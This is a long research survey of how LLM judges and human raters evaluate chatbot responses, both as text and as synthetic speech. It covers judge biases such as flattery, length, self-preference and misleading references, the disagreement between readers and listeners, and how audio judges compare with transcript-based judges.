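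Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected such verdicts for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each response to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The judges compared these two rewrites. Since a model had edited both, a judge's preference was not simply a reaction to machine editing. For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs. The researchers tested four reward models and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

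The models chose the list version in 89.5% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%, so most people must have preferred lists too. But the prompted judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The prompted judges also differed from people on length and vagueness, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs.

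The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. A judge can therefore match how often human raters choose flattery without agreeing with them on individual pairs.

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, people had chosen the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. A reward model can learn from such data to treat structure itself as a sign of quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the altered response was marked as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and the gap between the models' and people's rates of choosing the altered response fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. The retraining did not reduce scores on RewardBench.

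Other experiments make a wrong answer look better. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds equations, step headings and labels to wrong maths answers and leaves the correct ones as plain text. In other pairs, it makes the wrong answer sound more confident or cite invented research, and also weakens the correct answer. These pairs are useful as a stress test, but because both answers change at once, a wrong verdict can't be attributed to the citation or the confident tone alone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) is better suited to measuring single effects, because it alters one feature at a time and starts from pairs of similar length.

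### The judge's own text

A judge may pick its own answers because they are better, not because it is biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing the score a judge gives its own answer with an independent "gold" judgment. Even with this comparison, a judge's preference for its own wrong answers may not be bias, because it often occurs on questions the judge finds hard, where it may be bad at judging anyone's answer.

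Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and prefers the other model's wrong answer 36% of the time, only the 4-point difference is self-preference. In four earlier studies, this control accounted for an average of 90% of the self-preference originally measured.

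What remains may matter more for strong judges. These are the results for the Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaEval questions where the judge's own answer was worse.

| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Chance of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
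| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest models are close to guessing, although they look the most biased in the middle column. The larger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own text. These models date from 2024. Three other language models, rather than people, decided which answers were worse.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. To remove writing style altogether, the researchers had each model choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then had every model score the selections from 1 to 7. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After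 the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average advantage models gave their own selections was 0.003 points.

The bias returned when the selections were labelled. Those labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges shifted in the same direction. Hiding the author's identity is therefore an easy way to remove about 0.4 points of bias on this scale. The experiment can't rule out that a judge favours its own prose, because the selections contained none of it. Evidence on related models is also mixed, as judges in *Judging the Judges* did not consistently prefer text from their own model family.

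### Misleading references and invented authorities

A judge given a reference answer should grade against it, but may rely on what it learned in training instead. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones of the same type, such as a different person's name, and told judges to grade against them. The table shows accuracy on science questions when the replacement was random.

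| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

In each condition, half of the answers matched the reference, so a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. A judge that ignored the replacement reference and graded by the real facts would score 0%. Most errors were rejections of answers that matched the replacement. The drop in score almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's prior knowledge, so the judges could do the task but did not apply references that contradicted that knowledge.

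The paper calls this a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, partly because larger models did no better and changing the prompt helped little. Its results suggest otherwise for models trained to reason. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the ordinary one.

Judges can also rely too heavily on a wrong reference. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) gave five judges references that people had edited to contain a mistake. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' kappa with human experts fell to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. The two results are consistent if judges disregard absurd references but follow plausible ones. In the replacement experiment, GPT-4o lost 49 points on science questions with random replacements and 22 with plausible ones. Subtle mistakes are therefore more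 dangerous in practice, and they are common. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4 reference answers for MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or had faulty reasoning.

Citing an authority in a response can mislead a judge in a similar way. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), an early catalogue of judge biases, tested this with book citations, web references and quotations from famous people. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* tries to reduce such effects by warning the judge about the bias in advance, or by having it criticise its first verdict and then judge again. Neither method lets a judge without a search tool check whether a citation is real.

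### Questions the judge cannot answer

The most useful results in Krumdick and colleagues' study are for judges working without a good reference. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and human annotators marked 1,200 model responses to these and to the 40 MT-Bench questions. The study then split each judge's results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself. When GPT-4o marked one response at a time as correct or incorrect, its kappas were as follows.

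| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o got wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses little better than chance on questions it had itself got wrong. Lopsided labels can't explain this, because its kappa on the same responses was 0.81 once it had a correct reference. Using its own answer as the reference didn't help, because that answer repeated the mistake. A good reference also mattered more than a strong judge. On questions it could not answer, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 when choosing between a correct and an incorrect response with a human-written reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.30 without one.

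These judges were also more likely to pass a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or were given their own answer as the reference. An earlier study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that human-written references reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

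Writing and checking each finance question and its answer took about an hour. It takes less work to have a model write the reference and a person check it. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a kappa of 0.61 with its verified answers as references, 0.69 with human-written references and 0.46 with no reference. References can help even when many answers are acceptable. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), one way of using them raised the average agreement between pairs of judges from 76.6% to 81.4%.

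Newer models can answer more questions, so they should also be better judges of correctness. Norman and colleagues' results fit this. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 with GPT-4o to 0.49 with GPT-4.1 and 0.61 with GPT-5.4, while kappa on MT-Bench, which mostly measures preference, stayed at about 0.45. But a leaderboard of new models will always include questions near the limit of what its judge can answer, and those are the questions that separate the best systems.

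### Panels as a remedy

A panel of LLM judges helps when its members make different mistakes. *Reference-Guided Verdict* reported that combining three judges raised agreement with people to a kappa of 0.79. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding that several small judges from different model families can agree with human raters better than one large judge does.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three LLM judges never beat the best single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points. This comparison favours the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. The overlap in mistakes is harder to dismiss, since the three-judge median gave the same wrong answer in 73 of the 84 cases where a cheaper "decision model" was confidently wrong.

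Averaging the verdicts of a panel also doesn't remove a bias that all its judges share. For example, when Zarei and colleagues placed the summaries before the article, all four judges tended to favour the second summary. Running one judge with the summaries in both orders costs no more than adding a second judge, and it cancels the effect of position on the average verdict.

### Rankings and ordinary traffic

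A judge's mistakes can leave a ranking intact as long as they don't favour one system. Whether position bias favours one depends on the order of the answers. Suppose again that people prefer assistant A to assistant B on 70% of questions. A judge agrees with them on 60% of pairs and picks whichever answer comes first on the other 40%. If the order is random, the judge is right on half of that 40%, so item-level agreement is 80%. A still wins, with 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% of verdicts. If A's answer always comes second, A wins only 42% and the ranking reverses.

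Randomising the order protects the ranking from position bias, but nothing similar happens with length or flattery, which belong to the systems themselves.

A judge that is equally strict with every system also leaves the ranking intact. *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a finance benchmark, had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers by Claude Haiku 4.5. On one task, their accuracy scores differed by 0.037 on average, far too little to explain the gap between Haiku's score of 0.41 and the leading system's 0.77. But the check covered only Haiku's answers, so it could not show whether a judge favoured the leading system. The two judges' scores for citation quality had a rank correlation of −0.06, meaning that their rankings of the answers were almost unrelated.

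Controlled experiments also don't show how much a bias matters in ordinary use, because researchers choose pairs that isolate it. The summaries in the Guardian experiment were close to paraphrases of each other, so a judge had little besides position to distinguish them. Real answers differ in many ways at once, and a longer one may also be clearer, more accurate or more flattering.

A judge's bias toward a feature affects a leaderboard more when the systems differ in that feature more often. Suppose a judge chooses the flattering answer 80% of the time and people choose it 50% of the time. If one assistant flatters the user in 5% of its answers and its rival never does, the bias adds about 1.5 percentage points to the first assistant's win rate, or 30 points if it flatters in every answer.

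## The same responses read and heard

To get human labels for spoken responses, developers often convert text responses that people have already rated to speech and keep the labels, as Manakul and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena conversations. Those labels are valid only if listeners and readers prefer the same responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested this in *Same Words, Different Judgments* by giving identical responses to one group as text and to another as synthetic speech.

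### Two groups of raters, one set of responses

The responses came from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked to chatbots and rated the answers to their own messages. Broukhim and colleagues drew 100 prompts with two responses each, a quarter of them from the pairs that differed most in length. They left out anything offensive or distressing, so the results don't cover refusals or unsafe replies. They used the Kokoro speech synthesiser to convert all 200 responses to audio in the same neutral voice.

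The researchers recruited 106 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each to read or listen. Twelve failed an attention check that paired a sensible response with nonsense, which left 48 readers and 46 listeners. Each person rated about 20 pairs, so every response received 8 to 10 ratings from each group. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text and then read or heard the two responses one at a time. Listeners had to play each recording to the end before they could replay it. Everyone scored each response on a slider from 1 ("terrible") to 100 ("perfect"), with the numbers hidden, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

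### How many raters a score needs

Individual raters agreed weakly with one another. The single-rater ICC was 0.31 for listeners and 0.24 for readers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging scores across the whole panel raised the ICC to 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers. The averaging formula from earlier gives the ICC for panel sizes in between.

| Raters averaged | Listeners | Readers |
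|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

By a common convention, reliability is "moderate" from 0.5 and "good" from 0.75. To reach moderate reliability, a study would need three listeners or four readers per response. To reach good reliability, it would need seven listeners or ten readers. Many preference datasets have a single rater per comparison.

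Even an ICC of 0.81 doesn't necessarily mean that raters agree on which of two answers to the same question is better. The ICC is calculated across all 200 responses, so it also rises when raters agree that both answers to one question are better than both answers to another.

### Which response won

Broukhim and colleagues averaged each group's scores to find which response it preferred on each prompt. Readers and listeners preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts. The researchers describe this as near-chance agreement and warn against assuming that preferences collected from text apply to speech. But two panels with identical tastes would also disagree on many prompts, because both averages are noisy and some pairs are nearly tied.

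The table shows how much near-ties matter if readers and listeners truly prefer the same response by the same margin, given the noise the researchers measured on 30 of the prompts.

| True difference between the responses | Chance that two panels of about nine pick the same winner |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 5 points | 58% |
| 10 points | 75% |
| 20 points | 96% |

Nobody knows the true differences, but there are two ways to estimate what agreement to expect overall. If *r* is the correlation between the two panels' score gaps, and the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, then

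chance of the same winner = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

The first estimate uses an appendix in which the researchers repeatedly split one group's raters into random halves. Two halves of the readers picked the same winner only 54% of the time, and two halves of the listeners 56%. Full panels are twice as large and so less noisy. With that adjustment, readers and listeners with identical preferences would correlate at an *r* of about 0.28 and agree on about 59% of prompts. The second estimate treats the panel reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.74 as if they applied to the gap within a pair. The resulting *r* of 0.77 and 78% agreement are too high for the reason given above.

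Noise and near-ties alone would therefore produce between 22 and 41 disagreements per 100 prompts, and the study found 47. The range is wide because the split-half test covered only 30 prompts. By the researchers' criterion, agreement is evidence of a real difference in winners only if it falls below the range that random halves produce. That range is 43% to 70%, so the study's 53% agreement is not evidence of a real difference.

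Stronger evidence of a real difference comes from the study's statistical model of the individual ratings, which fitted much better when the effect of listening could vary from prompt to prompt. That effect had a standard deviation of 13 points across prompts, with no general shift in one direction. The model picks up changes in the strength of a preference as well as reversals, so it doesn't show how many winners truly changed.

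Conversational context may explain where the reversals occur. On 40 of the prompts, the user's message made sense only in light of the previous turn, and the winner changed on 68% of these. It changed on 35% of the self-contained prompts, which noise could easily produce. Noise pulls agreement towards 50% but not below it, so the 32% agreement on context-dependent prompts suggests that readers and listeners wanted different things. A result that far from 50% would still occur by chance about one time in 25, and the researchers offer context as a possible interpretation that they did not set out to test.

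The clearest case is a request for "an interesting fact about fishes". One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers scored the three-fact response 82 and the one-fact response 48, while listeners scored them 58 and 91. One listener complained that the longer response "went off course by providing 3 facts". The score difference between the two responses shifted by 67 points from readers to listeners. By a rough calculation, noise alone would rarely produce a shift of more than 40 points on even one of 100 prompts.

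In another case, a chatbot recommended something light to watch and then continued with invented dialogue. Readers barely marked it down, presumably because they could skip the extra text. Listeners had to sit through it and scored it 42 points below the alternative. Listeners can also miss faults that readers notice. When a user asked for a six-month wrestling storyline, readers penalised a response that stopped partway through, but listeners preferred it because it told a better story.

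The raters' written reasons are consistent with this. Listeners used the words "user" and "help" more often than readers, who used "detail" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners consider whether a response serves the person, while readers examine its content.

### Smaller gaps, length and order

Listeners chose a winner on smaller score differences than readers did. When readers picked a winner, the scores they gave the two responses differed by 42 points on average (median 34). For listeners, the average difference was 28 points (median 20). If a developer converted scores into preferences and treated any gap under 25 points as a tie, more than half of the listeners' actual choices would become ties. A cut-off for speech therefore has to be based on listeners' ratings.

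Longer responses scored higher in both groups, but the same increase in length added 4.9 points for readers and only 3.5 for listeners. The difference between those effects was barely significant (p = 0.045). A follow-up with new listeners and three more synthetic voices found that the size of this difference depends on the voice. These results are for the 30 prompts in the follow-up.

| Condition | Words per minute | Average gap when choosing a winner | Effect of length on score |
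|---|---|---|---|
| Text | n/a | 41 | 5.3 |
| Kokoro, original voice | 158 | 29 | 4.7 |
| Kokoro, male voice | 144 | 28 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-TTS, "Serena" | 131 | 26 | 3.0 |
| Chatterbox | 200 | 37 | 6.7 |

With Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, length helped a response more than it did in text, and the score gap returned most of the way to its level among readers. Listeners therefore cared less about length with some voices but not with others. The two slowest voices had the smallest length effects and the fastest had the largest, which would make sense if listeners resent the time a long answer takes. Four voices are too few to establish that, and Chatterbox differs from the others in pitch and speaker as well as speed.

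The gap also widened when listeners heard the earlier conversation with a different voice for each speaker, which brought it about two-thirds of the way to the readers' gap. It did not widen when both speakers had the same voice, but that result is harder to interpret because 10 of the 22 people in that condition gave nearly every response a similar score.

Readers and listeners both scored the second response about 2.6 points higher. Because readers did this too, the likely cause is getting the responses in sequence rather than listening to them. The effect is small compared with the usual gap between a winner and a loser, but it can decide a near-tie. Giving each order to half the raters cancels the effect in the average but not in a single person's choice, so Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting scores on a continuous scale for speech instead of either-or choices.

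### AI raters

The researchers also collected ten ratings per prompt, in each format, from three families of AI model. For speech, every model received the recording itself. In the main comparison, GPT-4o's average score for a response differed from the human average by 12.3 points for audio and 14.3 for text. An appendix repeats the analysis with two newer models. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from how far the people's and models' scores each exceeded those given by PRISM's original users.

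| AI rater | Mean error, audio | Mean error, text | Correlation, audio | Correlation, text | Points above people, audio | Points above people, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.3 | 14.3 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13.6 | 20.1 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash | 12.3 | 18.5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 10 | 3 |

All three models' ratings were closer to those of listeners than to those of readers. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that AI ratings are "viable proxies" for human ones in both formats. These results don't fully support that conclusion, because a model can have a low error and still prefer a different response than people do.

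Suppose listeners give two responses average scores of 78 and 72. A judge that scores them 75 and 77 has an average error of 4 points but picks the wrong winner, while one that scores them 93 and 87 has an average error of 15 points but picks the right one. Much of GPT-4o's error is of the second kind, which doesn't change the ranking, because it consistently scored responses about 10 points too high. Gemini's scores were much less inflated on average, but its error was larger, so more of its error must vary from response to response, which can change the winner.

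The correlations don't settle the question either because, like the ICC, they cover all 200 responses, so a model gets credit for recognising which questions drew good answers from both chatbots. Neither the main results nor the replication includes how often the AI and human raters preferred the same response in a pair. The researchers released their data, so anyone could calculate this. Because the human panels' ratings are so noisy, even a perfect judge would agree with them well under 100% of the time.

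### Using AI ratings to decide where people are needed

A more promising use of the model is to find the easy pairs. People agreed with each other more when GPT-4o gave the two responses very different scores. The gap between its scores correlated with human agreement at 0.23 for audio and 0.38 for text, and both newer models showed the same pattern, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.40. Part of this correlation arises because the ICC, which measures human agreement, rises when the responses differ more in quality. The gap is still useful because pairs with an obvious winner need fewer raters.

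Broukhim and colleagues sorted the prompts into fifths by the size of the AI gap and checked how often one human rater picked the same winner as the full panel.

| AI rating gap | One listener matches the panel | One reader matches the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest fifth | 52% | 49% |
| All prompts | 60% | 61% |
| Widest fifth | 76% | 78% |

The paper takes 50% as chance, but the rater's own score is included in the panel's average. If a nine-person panel rated at random, one member would match the panel about 61% of the time, assuming nobody gave both responses the same score. The 76% and 78% are therefore closer to chance than the 50% baseline suggests, though clearly better than the rest.

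The researchers suggest using two raters instead of three when the AI gap exceeds 9 points for audio or 23 for text. This saves a third of the ratings on those prompts, but they make up only a fifth of the total, so a project with 100 prompts would need 280 ratings instead of 300, a saving of about 7%. For audio, the other four-fifths of the prompts showed little trend. The researchers also chose the cut-offs on the same data they used to estimate the saving, so a developer should check the rule on new pairs before relying on it.

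### Responses written to be heard

Every response in the study was written to be read on a screen. An earlier experiment in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Cho, Jedema and colleagues, 2024) shows which qualities of such writing suffer when it is read aloud. Three people rated each of 80 GPT-4 answers, both as text and as synthetic speech, from 0 to 2 on six qualities.

| Quality | Read | Heard |
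|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the drops in the last three rows are statistically significant. The first three scores are so close to the maximum that a difference would have been hard to detect. When people marked down the length or the amount of information, they said it was too much about nine times in ten.

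This can be consistent with Broukhim and colleagues' finding that listeners still scored longer responses higher, because the two studies measured different things. A listener can find an answer too long and still think it better overall than a short one that leaves something out.

Cho and colleagues then built SpeechPref, a set of 20,000 comparisons by people who heard both responses without seeing the text. They used it to train two small models, and also wrote a prompt that combined advice for radio journalists, such as using simple words and sentences, with their own rules, such as avoiding lists. When the models had both the training and prompt examples, listeners preferred their responses to those of the original models, or called a tie, in about three-quarters of comparisons. Prompting alone cut GPT-4's answers from about 182 words to fewer than 40, and listeners also preferred the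 shorter answers.

Shorter answers were not always better. One of the trained models improved while its answers grew slightly longer, and it lost a comparison by answering a question about Goa's former coloniser with just "Portugal". A text-only reward model trained on the listeners' choices mostly ranked the systems as people did but exaggerated the differences between them. A text model can therefore learn some of what listeners prefer from the words alone.

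Broukhim and colleagues might therefore have found different results with responses written for speech, or with natural voices, which hesitate and carry emotion in ways their synthetic voices did not. It is also unclear how far either study applies outside English. Cho and colleagues' annotators came from English-speaking countries, and nearly 90% of Broukhim and colleagues' raters were native English speakers. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) translates SpeechPref into Japanese for training, which assumes that the response English speakers preferred to hear will still be the better one in Japanese.

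## Transcripts, raw audio and written acoustic descriptions compared

Two research groups have each tested different designs of speech judge on the same responses. Audio judges beat transcript judges in one study, but a transcript judge beat an audio judge in the other. Differences in speech recognition, tasks, labels and how ties were handled explain most of the conflict between the results.

### Benchmarks that judge only the words

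Some benchmarks for voice assistants avoid the problem by judging only text. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) put spoken questions to assistants and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers to open questions from 1 to 5. The judge read the assistants' own text output because some of the assistants couldn't speak. The benchmark doesn't transcribe the answers, although Chandra and colleagues later described it as judging transcripts.

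A transcript gives the judge the exact words, but a mumbled answer scores the same as a clear one. On VoiceBench, GPT-4o-Audio, which takes in and produces speech directly, scored 86.4 out of 100, while a pipeline that transcribed the question and passed it to GPT-4o scored 87.2. On SpeakBench, where the instructions ask for a particular delivery, GPT-4o-Audio had a win rate of 80% with human raters, compared with 58% for GPT-4o's text read out by a synthesiser. The two benchmarks also set different tasks, but VoiceBench's text-only scores could not have shown a difference in delivery.

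Later benchmarks also measure sound. According to *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025), VocalBench's test items, about 9,400 in all, cover how natural the voice sounds as well as the meaning, and SOVA-Bench also covers speech quality. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give a natural voice relative to a correct answer.

Text judges can agree well with people about what an assistant said. *MSI-Bench* (2026), which tests assistants in conversations with several speakers, used a judge to check responses against specific requirements. The judge matched human pass-or-fail labels 83% of the time (kappa 0.63), while two human raters matched each other 79% of the time (kappa 0.56). But the raters saw the judge's textual evidence, so the result doesn't show whether people who only listened would agree with the judge.

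### What recognition errors do to a verdict

When only a recording is available, a judge that reads transcripts depends on the speech recogniser. *Beyond WER* (2026) sorts recognition errors into six types, including similar-sounding words ("the break" for "tea break"), garbled names, missing words and words that nobody spoke. Most errors don't obscure which of two replies is better, but some are serious. For example, if a pharmacy's assistant correctly says "fifteen milligrams" and the recogniser writes "fifty", a careful judge will fail a safe answer.

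Transcription errors often fall on the words that matter most. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), errors often affected proper nouns and pronouns, and even the best transcript had two wrong place names. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found that rarer words had more errors, and that a recogniser with fewer errors overall sometimes did only marginally better on a measure that gives important words more weight. The share of words a recogniser gets wrong, which is the usual measure, is therefore a poor guide to how many of a judge's verdicts will change because of transcription errors.

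The same paper found that language models can correct many of the errors in a bad transcript. This helps when the error is in the user's question but is risky when it is in the response. A judge with only a transcript can't distinguish the recogniser's mistakes from the assistant's, so it may silently fix a word the assistant got wrong.

A language model can't repair a transcription error that produces another sensible sentence. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), one wrong character could change the question, and the resulting drop in performance was similar for weak and strong language models. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a stronger model sometimes helps. On real recordings of short questions, transcription lowered the score of a pipeline built on Llama 3.1 8B from 4.38 to 4.04, but GPT-4o's only from 4.63 to 4.47. This is probably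 because GPT-4o is better at guessing the intended word from context, which doesn't help when the wrong question is as plausible as the right one. Both studies tested models that answer questions, but a judge reading the same transcript would face the same problem.

### The same answers as text, audio and transcript

The published version of *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these errors affect a judge's verdicts. It used 7,800 items from Chatbot Arena, each with a question and two answers, and synthesised each item in one randomly chosen voice. The judges compared the answers as original text, as audio, and as transcripts from Whisper-base, one of the smallest versions of OpenAI's speech recogniser. The table shows how often each judge matched the human vote, counting a tie as a third verdict, with the system-level Spearman correlation in brackets.

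| Judge | Original text | Audio | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.3% (0.96) | 52.1% (0.97) | 47.9% (0.90) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.8% (0.97) | 55.0% (0.96) | 51.8% (0.93) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% (0.97) | 56.1% (0.97) | 53.1% (0.92) |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.3% (0.98) | 55.6% (0.97) | 53.0% (0.97) |

Switching from text to audio lowered each judge's agreement with human raters by less than 2 points, while switching to a transcript lowered it by about 4. If a serious recognition error makes a verdict no better than a random guess, the 4-point drop means that such errors affected about one verdict in six.

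The audio judges did better because they recovered the words more accurately than Whisper-base did. They did not gain from hearing tone of voice, since the votes came from readers and the prompt told the judges to ignore the voice. Every judge did slightly better with the original text than with audio, and a perfect recogniser would give the transcript judge that text.

Manakul and colleagues say that audio's advantage over transcripts is statistically significant only for Gemini 1.5 and 2.5. They probably mean the advantage in correlations, because even GPT-4o-Audio's 2.6-point gap in accuracy would be very unlikely to arise by chance on 7,800 items.

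An accuracy of 56% is also better than it looks, since chance is 33% and about a fifth of the votes are ties, which the prompt told judges to use sparingly. A judge that never called a tie and matched 56% of all votes would be right on 70% of the pairs with a winner. On MT-Bench, two human raters agreed only 63% of the time when ties were included.

The system-level correlations are high because each system's win rate averages over many verdicts. The paper's statistics imply that there are about 20 systems, each appearing in roughly 780 comparisons, so each win rate has a random error of about 2 points. On a random sample of 1,000 items, each system appears in about 100 comparisons and the error rises to about 5 points. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged from audio, its correlation was 0.81 on that sample, compared with 0.97 on the full set.

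Recognition errors were also unlikely to favour one system, because both answers in a pair used the same voice. Real assistants have different voices, and if a recogniser often mistranscribes one of them, that assistant can be ranked too low.

The study also tested two open-weight models, which were already poor judges of text. Switching from text to audio lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy from 35% to 33% and Typhoon2-Audio's from 44% to 43%. The paper calls these drops substantial, but they are similar to GPT-4o-Audio's. Accuracy fell sharply, to 6% and 10%, only when the two models had to speak their verdicts. Those figures are far below chance, which suggests that most of the spoken replies contained no usable verdict.

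### How to present recordings to an audio judge

Manakul and colleagues also tested ways of giving recordings to GPT-4o-Audio. They used six tasks with about 200 pairs of clips each. The judge decided whether two pronunciations matched, which clip was faster, whether two clips had the same speaker, and, in each of three languages, which clip had better speech quality.

| What the judge received | Average accuracy |
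|---|---|
| Two separate clips | 60.2% |
| Two separate clips and correct transcripts | 59.1% |
| Two separate clips and four worked examples, also as separate clips | 60.2% |
| Both clips joined in one file | 65.4% |
| Both clips joined in one file, with four worked examples joined in another | 66.9% |
| Two human annotators, for comparison | 76.2% |

Joining the two clips into one file, with a pause or tone between them, was the most useful change. On pronunciation, this alone raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average gain. The researchers suggest that switching between text and audio makes it harder for the model to compare the clips.

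Worked examples presented as separate clips had no average effect. When they were joined into one file, they raised the average by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Using six or eight examples instead of four lowered the average. Correct transcripts helped with pronunciation but reduced speaker identification accuracy from 62% to 52%, perhaps because they drew attention to the words.

On the three speech-quality tasks, pairwise comparison worked far better than pointwise scoring. GPT-4o-Audio picked the better clip 66% to 71% of the time when it compared the two directly, but only 47% to 53% of the time when it scored each clip separately from 1 to 5, counting ties as half correct. Giving it examples in a joined file brought pointwise accuracy to only 54% to 59%.

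The scores themselves were very inaccurate. Without examples, their mean squared error was above 3 on all three tasks. If the true ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, giving every clip a 3 would produce an error of only 1.3. A developer who needs an absolute quality score would therefore need to recalibrate this judge's scores before using them.

Small networks trained on listeners' ratings can beat a general audio judge on material similar to their training data. On the naturalness of synthetic English speech, MOSANET+ picked the better clip 85% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o-Audio when it was given joined clips and examples. On Thai pronunciation, they performed about equally, with MOSANET+ at 62.5% and GPT-4o-Audio at 64%. GPT-4o-Audio needed only a handful of labelled examples, while Manakul and colleagues estimate that people spent 25 hours labelling the data for MOSANET+.

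### Three specialised judges and a vote

SpeakBench requires a broader judgment because responses must get both the words and the performance right. One task is to count down at a pace that speeds up toward zero, and another is to whistle a tune that turns into a spoken greeting. Manakul and colleagues compared a single judge with their majority vote of three judges, which separately assessed words, delivery and technical quality. The table shows the correlation between the judges' ranking of 13 systems and the human ranking.

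| Method | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| One judge with four worked examples | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Three judges voting | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Three judges voting, with four worked examples | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The vote helped both models, but with only 13 systems the evidence is weak. The 0.91 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.97 and is the best of eight results. The largest error in the ranking that scored 0.91 was placing a pipeline of a speech recogniser, Llama 3 and a speech synthesiser third, when human raters placed it seventh.

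A correlation of 0.91 is also weak evidence that a judge agrees with humans on single responses. Chandra and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single audio judge on nearly all of the same SpeakBench pairs, and it matched the original human verdict only 51% of the time.

### From measurements to a verdict

Chandra and colleagues designed TRACE, the feature-description judge, to assess delivery without the expense of audio input. Whisper-large-v3, a much larger speech recogniser than Whisper-base, transcribes the responses. The text judge reads the transcripts with the written acoustic measurements and answers "1", "2", "both good" or "both bad" for each of content, voice quality and delivery, but gives no overall verdict.

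The overall verdict follows a fixed rule that depends on the dataset. On SpeakBench, the response with better content wins. If content is tied, delivery decides, and if delivery is also tied, voice quality decides. If all three are tied, the overall verdict is the same as the content verdict.

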